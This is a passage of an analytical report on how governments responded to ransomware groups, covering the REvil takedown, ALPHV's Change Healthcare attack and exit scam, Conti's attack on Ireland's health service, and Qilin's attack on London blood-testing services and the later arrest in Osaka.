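The remaining members brought REvil back in early September under a new administrator, who used the name 0_neday. They kept the old name and restored the old websites to prove that they were the same group. REvil's reputation was valuable enough that they took this risk while the FBI was hunting them.

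REvil rebuilt its sites from backups. The ally's hackers had got into REvil's systems before the July shutdown, so law enforcement already controlled some of the systems that 0_neday restarted, according to people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. Oleg Skulkin of the security company Group-IB said REvil had assumed its backups were clean, but they had been compromised, a tactic that ransomware hackers routinely use against their victims.

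The FBI shared what it had learned with Cyber Command. REvil ran its leak site on Tor, a network that conceals where a server is. A Tor site's address depends on a private key, and anyone with a copy of the key can set up another site at the same address. Officials told the Post that Cyber Command did this with keys stolen from REvil. Visitors could no longer reach the real site, which made it useless for threatening victims.

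0_neday posted on a crime forum as REvil discovered the intrusion. Only 0_neday and UNKN had held the keys to REvil's sites, and somebody had just used UNKN's, according to Computing's *REvil ransomware gang taken down in multi-country operation*. The members searched their servers, found nothing and carried on. A day later they searched again and found traces of the earlier break-in. Somebody had also changed a settings file so that 0_neday would connect to the intruder's copy of the site. "The server was compromised, and they were looking for me," 0_neday wrote on 17 October, then wished everyone luck and left.

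Alperovitch and Ward distinguish between the loss of REvil's website, a nuisance the group could have fixed, and the older break-in, which was far more frightening because whoever was behind it might have learned the members' real names. In their reading, 0_neday left to avoid arrest, and Cyber Command's operation mattered mainly because it led the group to discover that somebody had been watching it for months.

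REvil had other troubles by then. Affiliates were still trying to recover the money that UNKN had taken. Some accused the developers of building a backdoor into the ransomware that let the operators deal secretly with victims and cut affiliates out of the ransom. The group had reportedly started to offer affiliates 80% or even 90% of each payment, according to Sophos' *REvil ransomware gang allegedly forced offline by law enforcement counterattacks*, which may mean it was having trouble recruiting. In September, the security company Bitdefender, working with an unnamed law enforcement agency, released a free decryptor for REvil's earlier victims. The Record thought that 0_neday gave up partly because the group's reputation was beyond repair.

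The October operation finished off an already weakened group. It is better documented than DarkSide's closure, where the only evidence of a seizure was the group's own word. 0_neday's posts and the officials' later accounts agree on the main points but differ on some details. *U.S. military has acted against ransomware groups, general acknowledges* (2021), a New York Times report, dates the diversion of traffic to September, while the Post dates it to October. Kellermann said that the FBI, Cyber Command, the Secret Service and "like-minded countries" had taken part in action against such groups and that REvil was "top of the list". General Paul Nakasone, the head of Cyber Command, confirmed in December that the military had acted against ransomware groups and "imposed costs", but he would not name the groups.

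### Arrests outside Russia

Prosecutors had meanwhile identified the hacker behind the Kaseya attack as Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a 22-year-old Ukrainian affiliate of REvil. A grand jury in Texas indicted him in secret on 11 August, less than six weeks after the attack, and Polish authorities arrested him on 8 October after he travelled to Poland. He was extradited to the United States and pleaded guilty. In May 2024 a judge sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $16 million in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*. He had taken part in more than 2,500 attacks and demanded over $700 million in ransom.

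American officials believe that in August 2019 a second man, Yevgeniy Polyanin, broke into a Texas company that managed computers for local governments and used it to infect at least 20 of those governments, according to The Record (2021). The method resembled the Kaseya attack on a much smaller scale. Prosecutors charged him two years later, 13 days after Vasinskyi. The Kaseya attack may have led prosecutors to prioritize an old case, or the hacked servers may have supplied evidence they had lacked. Polyanin is Russian and remained at large, but the authorities seized $6.1 million that he held in an account at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

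The Justice Department announced both cases on 8 November. The same day, the Treasury sanctioned the two men and Chatex, a cryptocurrency exchange that handled ransoms, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information on REvil's leaders. Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced the arrests of seven affiliates who had demanded more than $230 million since 2019.

Attorney General Merrick Garland said that REvil's victims had paid at least $200 million, so the $6.1 million seized from Polyanin was at most about 3% of what they paid. The courts later confirmed that seizure and the forfeiture of almost 40 bitcoin from other members.

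### The Russian cases

The arrests Russia announced on 14 January 2022 looked like a much heavier blow. FSB officers searched 25 addresses and seized 426 million roubles, $600,000, €500,000 and 20 expensive cars. The FSB said it had identified every member of REvil and that the group and its infrastructure no longer existed, according to Interfax's *FSB says it busted REvil cybergang at U.S. request*.

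Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called the arrests "ransomware diplomacy". He read them as a Russian offer to keep helping with such cases if the United States did not impose severe sanctions over Ukraine. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and cooperation on the case appears to have ended then. The prosecutions continued. DataBreaches had expected Russia to drop the charges once the Americans lost interest, and could not see what Moscow gained from pursuing them.

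Only eight of the 14 came to trial, all for payment-card fraud. None of the four men sentenced in 2024 had confessed. Two of them were also convicted of using and distributing malicious software. One of those two, Daniil Puzyrevsky, got the longest sentence, six years. Greig noted in *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison* that he was seen as the group's leader. The court that freed the other four in 2025 confiscated two BMWs, nearly 52 million roubles and $497,000 from one of them, according to The Record.

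These were real punishments, since even the men released in 2025 had spent more than three years in custody. But Shchukin was not among the eight. The FSB said the Americans had told it about the group's leader, and if that leader was UNKN, he seems to have escaped prosecution. A Justice Department filing in February 2023 linked Shchukin to a wallet holding more than $317,000. In March 2026, at Germany's request, EU Most Wanted published a page on him, *SHCHUKIN, DANIIL MAKSIMOVICH* (2026). German police accuse him and another Russian, Anatoly Kravchuk, of helping carry out at least 130 acts of computer sabotage and extortion in Germany, and believe Shchukin is probably in Russia.

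### Did going on the offensive work?

Alperovitch and Ward think governments should do more of what broke up REvil. They argue that neither better defences nor threats of punishment had solved the ransomware problem, and that REvil's collapse showed that ransomware criminals fear prison, since someone who has already made millions has little reason to risk it for more. They recommend large rewards for information, which make every associate a possible informer, and messages that show criminals how much investigators know about them. A hacker might receive a text from an unknown number containing a copy of their passport, their home address and their next travel plans.

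The case against this is that the fear ended REvil's business but not the careers of the people in it. The security company Digital Shadows warned in October 2021 that affiliates untouched by the operation might return under a new name, according to Computer Weekly's *Multi-government operation targets REvil ransomware group* (2021). Experts quoted in DW's *US 'welcomes' Russian arrests of REvil ransomware gang* (2022) said that REvil had dissolved itself months before the Russian arrests and that its members had moved on to other schemes. American officials believe that the hacker who attacked Colonial Pipeline had made a similar move earlier, joining REvil when DarkSide closed.

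REvil lost its leader and its money but restarted after two months offline. After it learned that investigators had been inside its servers, it never regained its old position, though DataBreaches mentions a brief later reappearance. This is good evidence that covert access can destroy a group, even one in a safe haven. It is much weaker evidence that the members stopped committing crimes, since most of them were never publicly identified. A month after 0_neday left, Vorndran told Congress that the FBI had seen no decrease in ransomware attacks from Russia. But a month is too short for a fair test, and he estimated that the bureau saw at best a fifth of intrusions in the United States.

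## Change Healthcare, 2024: a group that had already been raided

In February 2024 a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a payments processor owned by the insurance company UnitedHealth Group, stopped pharmacies and hospitals across the United States from billing insurers. The ransomware belonged to ALPHV, also called BlackCat, a group whose websites the FBI had seized two months earlier. ALPHV collected about $22 million and shut down, apparently cheating the affiliate who had carried out the attack. The FBI's raid had hurt the group but had also left it with fewer reasons to hold back.

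### From DarkSide to ALPHV

ALPHV appeared in November 2021, the month BlackMatter closed, according to Digital Watch's *FBI, CISA, and HHS warn against ALPHV/BlackCat ransomware targeting US healthcare sector*. The HIPAA Journal's *Blackcat Affiliate Behind Change Healthcare Ransomware Claims Group Stole $22 Million Ransom* describes ALPHV as a rebrand of BlackMatter, and BlackMatter as a rebrand of DarkSide, the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack. It dates the last rebrand to February 2022, which leaves some doubt about how directly ALPHV followed BlackMatter. The FBI's link between the groups' developers and money launderers is still the best evidence of a connection, but it shows only that their staff overlapped, not who was in charge.

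ALPHV, the newest name, was also the most profitable. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, counted about $395.3 million in ransoms paid to ALPHV, more than for any other ransomware in its analysis of 2022 to 2024, according to American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators*. DarkSide had taken about $90 million. If these were largely the same people, they lost two brand names and some months of income to the pressure of 2021, but their next operation took more than four times as much in ransoms as DarkSide had.

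### The raid of December 2023

ALPHV's main website went offline on 10 December 2023, and its administrators blamed a hardware failure. Both details come from a timeline by vx-underground, a group that collects malware, which Breached.Company's *Disrupting ALPHV BlackCat* reproduces. A likelier reason became public on 19 December, when the Justice Department announced that the FBI had got into ALPHV's network and seized several of its sites. Police in Germany, Denmark, Britain, Australia, Spain, Switzerland and Austria had helped.

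The FBI had also built a decryptor. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Prolific ALPHV/Blackcat Ransomware Variant*, the FBI had offered it to more than 500 victims and had so far worked with dozens of them. Insurance Journal's *US Seizes BlackCat Ransomware Site, Offering Decryption Tool* (2023) reported instead that the tool had enabled the authorities to help more than 500 victims restore their systems. The department said the work had spared some victims ransom demands of about $68 million, and later raised its estimate to $99 million. That is about a quarter of what FinCEN says ALPHV's victims paid, so the decryptor alone probably made the operation worthwhile.

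The number of ALPHV's victims seems to have prompted the raid more than any one attack did. The group had attacked well-known companies, including the casino company MGM Resorts, and it courted attention. *ALPHV/BlackCat ransomware operation disrupted, but criminals threaten more attacks* (Cluley, 2023) notes that in November it had even filed a complaint with the SEC, the US securities regulator. But the Justice Department stressed the scale of the group's business. ALPHV had hit more than 1,000 victims, and over the previous 18 months it had become the second most prolific ransomware service in the world.

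ALPHV was back within hours and went on naming new victims, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Its operators said they had "unseized" their websites, a word SC Media's *Feds* repeats. The FBI could embarrass ALPHV by putting a seizure notice on its leak site, but this didn't lock the group out. The site ran on Tor, as REvil's had, so operators who still had its private key could replace the notice.

The operators then raised affiliates' commissions to as much as 90% and formally lifted any restriction on attacking hospitals and other health care providers, according to Krebs on Security (2024). Both changes make sense as reactions to the raid. Affiliates now had reason to fear that the FBI was watching ALPHV, so the group had to pay them more. And if ransomware groups spare hospitals mainly to avoid police attention, as British agencies believe, the restriction was of little use once the FBI was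 already pursuing the group.

### Did the raid lead to the attack?

On 27 February 2024, six days after the attack on Change, CISA, the FBI and the US health department warned hospitals about ALPHV in an update to *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory first issued in December. They reported that health care was the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims whose data ALPHV had leaked since mid-December. The agencies thought this was "likely in response" to a post in which ALPHV's administrator had encouraged affiliates to attack hospitals.

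The figures cannot show whether health care's share of victims rose after the raid, because the agencies did not say how many of the 70 victims were in health care or what the share had been before. Health care could be the most common sector and still account for less than half of the victims, although SC Media reported that it accounted for most of them. The count also leaves out victims who paid before ALPHV published anything.

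Affiliates had been attacking health care under the old rules, too. The Justice Department listed health facilities among ALPHV's victims in its December announcement. McKeon's *DOJ Disrupts BlackCat Ransomware Variant, Offers Decryption Key to Victims* reports that ALPHV claimed an attack in November on Henry Schein, a large distributor of medical supplies. The US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* describes two affiliates who attacked medical firms during 2023 and caused a leak of patient data from a doctor's office. ThreatDown's *ALPHV is singling out healthcare sector, say FBI and CISA* states the company's long-held view that ransomware groups ignore their own promises to spare the sector, but it describes ALPHV's particular focus on health care as fairly new.

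Change may not have been off limits even before the raid, because it is a payments company and not a hospital. Its parent is also rich enough to interest any affiliate. The hacker who claimed the attack said they were a long-standing affiliate, so the new commission may not have been what drew them in. The raid and the administrator's post probably encouraged some attacks on health care, but nobody has shown that they caused this one. It is clearer that the raid failed to prevent it. Two months after the FBI announced that it was inside their network, ALPHV's operators could still supply working ransomware and collect a very large ransom.

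### One company between patients and insurers

When a pharmacy in the United States fills a prescription, it usually checks electronically whether the patient's insurer will pay. Hospitals and doctors also bill insurers electronically. Change carries many of these messages and the payments that follow. It claims to complete 15 billion transactions a year, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library (HSDL), and HealthExec's *Feds make it official* calls it the largest processor of medical claims in the country.

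The attack came to light on 21 February, and many of Change's systems went offline. Pharmacies could not confirm what insurers would cover, and care providers could not file claims or receive payment. Many patients paid for medicines and treatment themselves, The Hill reported. Hospitals and independent practices worried about how long they could keep treating patients without income. HSDL cites an estimate that some care providers were losing $100 million a day. As with Colonial's pipeline, most of the public harm fell on people who depended on the company and had no quick substitute.

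UnitedHealth bought Change for $13 billion in 2022 over the Justice Department's opposition. The department had argued that the purchase would give UnitedHealth its rivals' data and too much power over the claims business, according to Healthcare Dive (2025). The attack revived that objection, even though it had been about competition rather than security.

The estimated number of people whose data the hackers took grew during the investigation. Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress in May 2024 that about a third of Americans would be affected. The official estimate was later 100 million, then rose to about 192 million, more than half the population. The attack accounted for 79% of the people affected by large health data breaches in the United States in 2024, according to Paubox's *OCR reports 242 million records exposed in 2024*.

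UnitedHealth's costs rose in much the same way. The company first expected to spend up to $1.6 billion, but the total reached $3.09 billion by the end of 2024. That included $2.2 billion for the direct response and $867 million for disrupted business, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*. In January 2026 UnitedHealth announced a further charge for everything that remained. About $800 million of it was for loans to care providers and other customer balances that the company no longer expected to collect, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results Teleconference Prepared Remarks* (2026). Adding that $800 million to the 2024 total gives about $3.9 billion, and the ransom was less than 1% of that sum.

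### The ransom and the exit scam

On 1 March 2024, 350 bitcoin, worth about $22 million, arrived at an address that researchers had already linked to ALPHV. At the time, Change would not confirm or deny that it had paid.

Two days later somebody using the name Notchy posted a complaint on Ramp, an exclusive Russian-language forum for ransomware criminals. Notchy claimed to be the affiliate behind the attack and said that Change had paid for a decryptor and the deletion of its data. ALPHV had then suspended Notchy's account, according to the post, and kept making excuses instead of paying Notchy. Notchy also claimed to still have the stolen data, four terabytes according to Krebs on Security and six according to The HIPAA Journal.

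ALPHV's representative replied on 5 March that there was "no sense in making excuses". The representative wrote that the operators had known about the problem but had decided to close the project because "we got screwed by the feds". An FBI seizure notice appeared on ALPHV's website.

The seizure notice was fake. Fabian Wosar, head of ransomware research at Emsisoft, examined the page's code and found that somebody had reposted a saved copy of the FBI's December notice. Police who had seized the site would have had no reason to use a saved copy. Wosar's contacts at Europol and Britain's NCA said their agencies had taken no part in any recent takedown. The FBI did not comment, so the evidence is slightly incomplete, but the code is hard to explain any other way.

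Notchy didn't believe the story either, and told the operators to "stop blaming the feds", according to SecureWorld (2024). Ramp's administrator banned ALPHV. The operators put their source code up for sale for $5 million, according to the DataBreaches post *More Woes for Change Healthcare and Patients* (Dissent, 2024).

DarkSide's operators gave their affiliates much the same excuse in 2021, and part of it may have been true. The case for an exit scam is far stronger with ALPHV, because its operators forged the evidence for their excuse. It was plausible only because the FBI had really raided the group in December.

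### Why cheating paid

Affiliates face the same problem as victims. They do their part first and must trust the operators to do theirs. The reputation model that Cartwright and Cartwright built for victims can be adapted to show when operators will keep their word. Let *R* be the ransom, *s* the operators' share of it, and *V* what the operators expect to earn in future if affiliates go on trusting them. Paying the affiliate brings in *sR* + *V*. Keeping everything brings in *R* and ends the business. Cheating is more profitable when

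(1 − *s*)*R* > *V*

ALPHV's ransom from Change was unusually large, and the raid had made cheating more tempting in two ways. First, it lowered *V*, because a group whose network the FBI had entered could not expect many more profitable years. Second, it lowered *s*. ALPHV kept 20% of ransoms in 2023, but after the raid it offered some affiliates up to 90%, which left as little as 10% for the operators. Notchy's exact terms are not public, but Notchy claimed "affiliate plus" status, which carried a better rate.

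At a 10% share, the operators gained $19.8 million by keeping all of Change's ransom. To earn that much in commission, they would have needed another $198 million in ransoms, about half of the total FinCEN counted for ALPHV. At the old 20% share, cheating would have gained them $17.6 million, which they could have earned in commission from another $88 million in ransoms. The larger share that ALPHV offered affiliates to win them back therefore gave its operators much less reason to stay honest with them.

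The penalty for cheating was also light. The HIPAA Journal predicted that the operators would suffer little beyond some difficulty recruiting for their next brand. Even that may overstate the penalty, because a new name protects operators from angry affiliates as well as from the police. DarkSide's operators left affiliates complaining of unpaid shares, and if they went on to run ALPHV, they still found enough hackers to build a bigger business.

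Notchy had no legal recourse but still had the data. In early April the affiliate listed Change on a dark web site and threatened to sell the data unless the company paid, Dissent reported. The site belonged to RansomHub, another ransomware group. The people who had attacked Change with ALPHV's software could therefore try to extort it again after ALPHV was gone.

Change's payment failed to secure the data because it went to ALPHV's operators, while the affiliate, Notchy, held the files. The operators could supply a decryptor, but they could not delete the files from Notchy's computers, and by cheating Notchy they gave the affiliate a strong motive to use the files. Dmitry Smilyanets, the Recorded Future analyst who found Notchy's complaint, had warned of this in March. Paying Notchy in full might have prevented the second demand, but Change would still have had to trust a criminal's claim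 that no copies were left.

### How the government responded

Officials first had to keep care providers in business. The federal government took emergency measures, but much of the money came from UnitedHealth, which lent providers $9.03 billion in 2024. According to cash-flow figures on edgar.tools, providers repaid $4.51 billion that year and $1.68 billion in 2025, leaving about $2.8 billion outstanding before any write-offs.

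UnitedHealth also came under scrutiny. White House officials met Witty to discuss the attack by 12 March, less than three weeks after it began, and Congress questioned him in May. The argument over the loans lasted much longer. The company's move to end the loan programme upset many medical practices that still owed money, and Senators Wyden and Warren later wrote to UnitedHealth and its subsidiary Optum.

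The government did little new against the attackers themselves, at least in public. On 15 February, six days before Change's systems went down, the State Department offered up to $10 million for information on ALPHV's leaders and up to $5 million for information on others who took part in its attacks. On 27 March, it again offered up to $10 million for information on ALPHV. Reuters linked the March offer to the UnitedHealth attack, in a story carried by KFF Health News' *State Department Offers $10 Million To Help Catch UnitedHealth Hackers*. The March announcement did not mention Change, as SecurityWeek pointed out, but its reference to ALPHV's affiliates suggests that the attack prompted it.

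The response of 2021 was faster and more forceful in most respects:

| | Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Kaseya, 2021 | Change Healthcare, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action against the group's servers | Companies and agencies cut some off within a day | An ally hacked them by July; Cyber Command diverted the leak site by October | The FBI raided them two months before the attack; none known after it |
| Ransom recovered | 85% of the bitcoin, after one month | Kaseya refused to pay | None announced |
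| Reward offered | After six months | After four months | After five weeks, renewing an earlier offer |
| First known charges over the attack | None | After less than six weeks | None by July 2026 |

Only the reward offer came sooner in 2024 than after the Colonial Pipeline attack, and it largely repeated an earlier offer. This comparison is evidence against the idea that governments escalate whenever an attack is visible enough. The attack on Change disrupted health care for weeks and exposed the data of more than half the country's people, which makes it at least as serious as a fuel shortage of a few days. Yet the known action against the attackers was weaker.

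There are several possible reasons. ALPHV closed 13 days after the attack, so there was soon no group left to disrupt. The FBI had also used its best tools in December, when it revealed its access to ALPHV's network and gave the operators a chance to rebuild out of its reach. Tracing the ransom may have been harder as well. Colonial gave the FBI the hackers' bitcoin address on the day it paid, but it is not publicly known whether Change did the same. Some of the response may also be secret, as the hacking of REvil's servers was at first.

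### Who went to prison

American courts have sentenced three American security professionals for working with ALPHV, though not for the attack on Change. Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino extorted about $1.2 million in bitcoin from one victim and split their 80% share three ways. Goldberg and Martin, who attacked medical firms in 2023, each received four years in prison on 30 April 2026. Goldberg had tried to flee, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries.

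Martino received a 70-month prison sentence in July 2026. He negotiated with attackers for a company that helped ransomware victims. From April 2023 he secretly told ALPHV's side how much his employer's clients were prepared to pay, and ALPHV paid him for it. American Banker reports that the attackers extracted $75.25 million from these clients. The authorities seized $10 million in assets from him, including a food truck and a luxury fishing boat, according to the US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

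These penalties are heavy, and they show that police can reach ALPHV's associates years later. But all three men lived in the United States and committed their crimes before the end of 2023, so their sentences are weak evidence of how much danger operators in a safe haven face.

The affiliates behind the Change attack were still unidentified in July 2026, according to *Переговірника з питань програм-вимагачів у Флориді засудили за допомогу банді* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on Martino's sentence. The security company Menlo Security speculated in 2024 that Notchy probably had ties to Chinese state hackers, based on tactics and old forum posts, but nobody has confirmed this. The Justice Department was still advertising rewards for information about ALPHV when it announced Martino's sentence.

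## Hospital attacks in Ireland, 2021, and London, 2024

The attack on Change Healthcare harmed patients mostly by delaying payments, but two attacks in Europe interrupted treatment directly. In May 2021 the Conti group forced Ireland's public health service to switch off all its computers. In June 2024 the Qilin group disabled a blood-testing service that several London hospitals relied on, which contributed to a patient's death. Neither attack brought a response as fast or as forceful as the one against DarkSide. Conti collapsed a year after the Irish attack, mainly for unrelated reasons. Police have arrested one alleged member of Qilin, which was still the world's most active ransomware group in November 2026.

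### Ireland's health service

The Health Service Executive (HSE) provides all of Ireland's public health care and has more than 130,000 staff. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, an employee opened a malicious Excel file that had come by email on 18 March 2021. The file let hackers into the network, where they stayed for eight weeks.

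Conti's hackers first reached the HSE's servers on 7 May, the day Colonial Pipeline found its ransom note. Over the next five days, while American filling stations ran out of fuel, they broke into seven hospitals. They set off the ransomware at one in the morning on 14 May, the day after Biden's threat and DarkSide's disappearance. The reaction to the Colonial attack led some rival groups to announce new rules against attacking hospitals, but Conti's hackers still finished the attack they had already begun.

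The HSE also missed chances to stop the attackers. One hospital noticed malicious activity on 10 May, and the HSE's antivirus supplier sent a warning on 13 May, but the HSE did not open an investigation. Another hospital and the Department of Health detected and blocked attacks on their own networks.

The HSE shut down all of its systems to contain the damage. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones, and went back to pen and paper. The Stack reported that the ransomware affected more than 80% of the HSE's computer systems and that 31 of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy. HHS, the US health department, called it the largest known attack on a health service's computers.

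The Irish government said the same day that it would not pay. On 20 May the HSE obtained a court order against anyone sharing the stolen data, and at about the same time the attackers posted a link to a free decryption key. The key worked, but the HSE took until 21 September to recover all its servers. That was 130 days after the attack, compared with an average of 70 days for organisations to resolve a breach, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). PwC thought that recovery without the key would have taken considerably longer and that the HSE would probably have lost data permanently, because it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically.

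Nobody has established why Conti gave the key away. The hackers still threatened to publish the patient data, so they kept part of their leverage. They may have wanted to reduce the public harm while still hoping for a payment, as DarkSide's operators had tried to do ten days earlier. If so, this is further evidence that criminals were worried about notoriety that month. But that worry did not make Conti avoid health care in general. The FBI had counted at least 16 Conti attacks on American health care organisations by the day the key appeared.

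Ireland's response was mostly about recovery. The HSE called in the national police (the Garda), Interpol and Ireland's cybersecurity centre. The Irish Defence Forces helped organise the work to get hospitals running again, whereas US Cyber Command later attacked REvil's website. In September 2021 the Garda also seized several internet domains used in the attack. It said computers around the world had tried to contact those domains 753 times, and that the seizure had probably prevented a ransomware attack each time.

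That may have spared many victims, but Conti remained one of the most active ransomware groups in the world. The FBI estimated that by January 2022 it had attacked more than 1,000 victims and collected more than $150 million in ransom.

### What ended Conti

Conti closed in May 2022, a year after its attack on the HSE. Governments played only a small part in the events that led to the closure.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Who acted |
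|---|---|---|
| 21 February | A message tells staff that the boss is apparently lying low because of outside attention, and that the reserve fund did not cover the last wages | Conti's managers |
| 25 February | Conti declares support for the Russian government, a day after the invasion of Ukraine | Conti |
| 27 February | Somebody begins publishing Conti's internal chats | A Ukrainian with access to them |
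| April | Hackers lock computers at Costa Rica's finance ministry | Conti |
| 6 May | The State Department offers up to $10 million for information on Conti's leaders | The US government |
| 19 May | Conti takes its internal systems offline | Conti |

Conti's declaration of support for Russia was probably its worst mistake. The group had Ukrainian members and associates, and it softened the statement almost at once, but the leaker had already decided to act. The leak eventually ran to more than 60,000 messages and exposed the group's wages, methods and nicknames. The declaration also made victims reluctant to pay, because Western governments were imposing sanctions on Russia and a company that paid a group openly loyal to Moscow might be breaking the law. Governments therefore contributed to Conti's end, although they had designed the sanctions to punish the invasion.

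The attack on Costa Rica came closest to the pattern expected from a visibility threshold. It disrupted tax collection and customs, and the new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency when he took office on 8 May. The American reward offer mentioned Costa Rica, and Conti's systems went offline 13 days after the offer. But AdvIntel, a security company that followed the group closely, concluded that Conti's leaders had spent about two months preparing to break up the group. It believed the attack was partly meant to keep Conti's name in the news while members moved to other groups. If AdvIntel was right, the reward came too late to have caused the closure.

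The US reward offer for Conti's leaders also came almost a year after the attack on the HSE. The United States had not offered a reward in response to the shutdown of Ireland's hospitals, but it did when Conti disrupted another country's taxes and trade, after the group had also taken Russia's side in a war. The two responses are hard to compare because the State Department's reward programme was growing during that year. It did not offer money for DarkSide's and REvil's leaders until November 2021.

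Hospitals gained little from Conti's closure. On 31 May, less than two weeks later, a group called Hive attacked Costa Rica's public health service. Conti's former members joined several other groups, including a new one called Black Basta.

A few people later faced prosecution. In September 2023 American prosecutors announced charges against four alleged Conti conspirators, who were beyond the reach of American police. The prosecutors accused one of them of attacking Scripps Health, a Californian hospital chain, in the same month as the HSE attack. In July 2023, at the request of the United States, Irish police had arrested a Ukrainian man living in Cork, and Ireland extradited him in October 2025. The American case against him concerns victims in Tennessee, not the HSE. Ireland could help because he lived there, but the arrest still came more than two years after the HSE attack.

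### London's blood tests

On 3 June 2024, Qilin attacked Synnovis, which analyses blood and other samples for hospitals and doctors' practices in southeast London. Two large hospital trusts, King's College and Guy's and St Thomas', lost much of their ability to test blood, and a memo to staff described a major effect on transfusions, according to ABC News' *Investigation of Russian hack on London hospitals may take weeks*. Hospitals could not quickly match blood types, so they used more type O, which is safe for most patients, and it ran short.

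The hospitals were still cancelling hundreds of operations and appointments more than two weeks later. They and local practices eventually cancelled more than 10,000 appointments, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death at London NHS Trust*. Hackread's *Qilin Ransomware Attack on NHS Causes Patient Death in London* reports that Synnovis also had to throw away 20,000 samples from 13,500 patients because they had degraded before testing. It also reports nearly 600 patient safety incidents linked to the attack, two of them severe.

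One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly. The trust investigated and found that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, was one of several contributing factors, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS*. It withheld the other factors to protect the patient's confidentiality. Some headlines overstate the finding by saying simply that the attack caused the death. The finding is still unusually strong evidence that a ransomware attack contributed to a death, because hospitals can seldom trace a particular patient's death to a computer failure. It became public only in June 2025, a year after the attack.

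Qilin demanded $50 million, according to SC Media UK's *NHS Attackers Leak Patient Data*. Synnovis and the hospital trusts decided together not to pay, and Qilin published almost 400 gigabytes of data, including patients' names and descriptions of their blood tests.

British agencies helped to deal with the stolen data, but no British operation against Qilin's servers has become public. Britain had the skills for one, since the NCA had led the takedown of LockBit four months before the attack. The government's main policy change addressed ransomware in general. In July 2025 it announced plans to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. The ban would reduce the reward for attacking hospitals, but it would not have changed the outcome at Synnovis, which refused to pay.

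Police paid more attention to Qilin after the London attack, but the group soon hit the government of Palau and one of the largest newspaper chains in the United States, according to Greig (2026) in *Japan confirms arrest of Russian Qilin operative, extradition to Germany*. In 2025 its victims included Kuala Lumpur's international airport and the Japanese drinks company Asahi. Cisco Talos, in *An overview of ransomware threats in Japan in 2025*, attributed 22 of the 134 ransomware incidents reported in Japan that year to Qilin and expected the group to do more damage in 2026 unless something disrupted it.

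By the middle of 2026, Qilin had named more victims than any other group for 13 months in a row. In August it claimed an attack on the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, and allegedly stole information about people the bureau was investigating. The choice of victim suggests that Qilin did not fear American attention.

### The arrest in Osaka

Germany has acted against Qilin over a much smaller crime than the London attack. In September 2024 Qilin attacked a logistics company in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia and demanded $165,000 in bitcoin. The state's police opened a covert investigation and got into the group's network and the computer of a Russian developer known online as "snake", according to The Insider's *Japan extradites Russian man to Germany over role in Qilin ransomware group* (2026). There they learned that he planned a holiday in Japan.

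Japanese police arrested the man, whom German media call Vladimir K., at a hotel in Osaka on 26 May 2026. Germany and Japan have no extradition treaty, so a court had to review the case. The Insider reports that he was on a flight to Frankfurt on 2 October, and RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Düsseldorf* (2026) also places the transfer in the week before 7 October, but Greig repeats a Japanese report that dates it to June. *Düsseldorf* describes him as the first presumed member of Qilin the authorities have arrested. Investigators have identified three more leading members and believe they are in Russia.

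German detectives are also looking at whether the suspect took part in the Synnovis attack, and British police are considering whether their own inquiry could support a charge of unlawful killing, according to BBC reporting cited in *Police arrest Qilin ransomware suspect on holiday* (Cluley, 2026). Such a charge would be much more serious than the hacking and extortion charges that usually follow ransomware attacks. But German police began looking at the attack that harmed patients only after a logistics company's complaint had led them to a suspect.

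The arrest has not visibly slowed Qilin. The group lost first place to a rival, The Gentlemen, in July, then named 159 organisations in August, its busiest month of the year up to then, according to IntelFusions' *Qilin retakes the ransomware top spot from The Gentlemen* (2026). These counts come from leak sites, where a group can exaggerate and choose when to publish. IntelFusions thinks the change of leader had more to do with the timing of The Gentlemen's announcements than with how well either group was doing. In November, Krebs reported in *Who Runs the Ransomware Group Qilin?* (2026) that Qilin had claimed at least 365 victims in three months.

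It is too early to call the operation a failure, because the public heard about the arrest only in October and the police may have information from Qilin's network that they have not yet used. In the REvil case, months passed between the first break-in and the group's collapse.

Krebs also traced Qilin's administrator, through old usernames and leaked records, to a 36-year-old man in St Petersburg. No police force has publicly confirmed the identification. Leaked flight records suggest that the man has never flown out of Russia and often travels to Sochi, a Black Sea resort. If Krebs has the right person, the leader has stayed in Russia, where German police cannot arrest him, while the developer was caught because he took a holiday abroad and went to prison.

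Qilin has attacked far more organisations than DarkSide did, but has collected much less from each on average. Over four years it has reportedly hacked more than 4,000 organisations and demanded $2.9 billion, but collected a little over $140 million, about 5% of what it asked for. DarkSide collected almost two-thirds as much from a few dozen victims in less than a year. Qilin has become the most active ransomware group in the world, though most of its attacks attract little notice outside the places they hit.

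### Why the response was weaker than in America

DarkSide and REvil also worked largely from Russia, so the attackers' location cannot explain why Ireland and Britain did less than the United States. It does help explain why Britain could achieve so little through diplomacy after the Synnovis attack. In 2021 the United States could still give Russia names and hope for arrests, but by 2024 Russia had been at war in Ukraine for two years and Britain was arming Ukraine.

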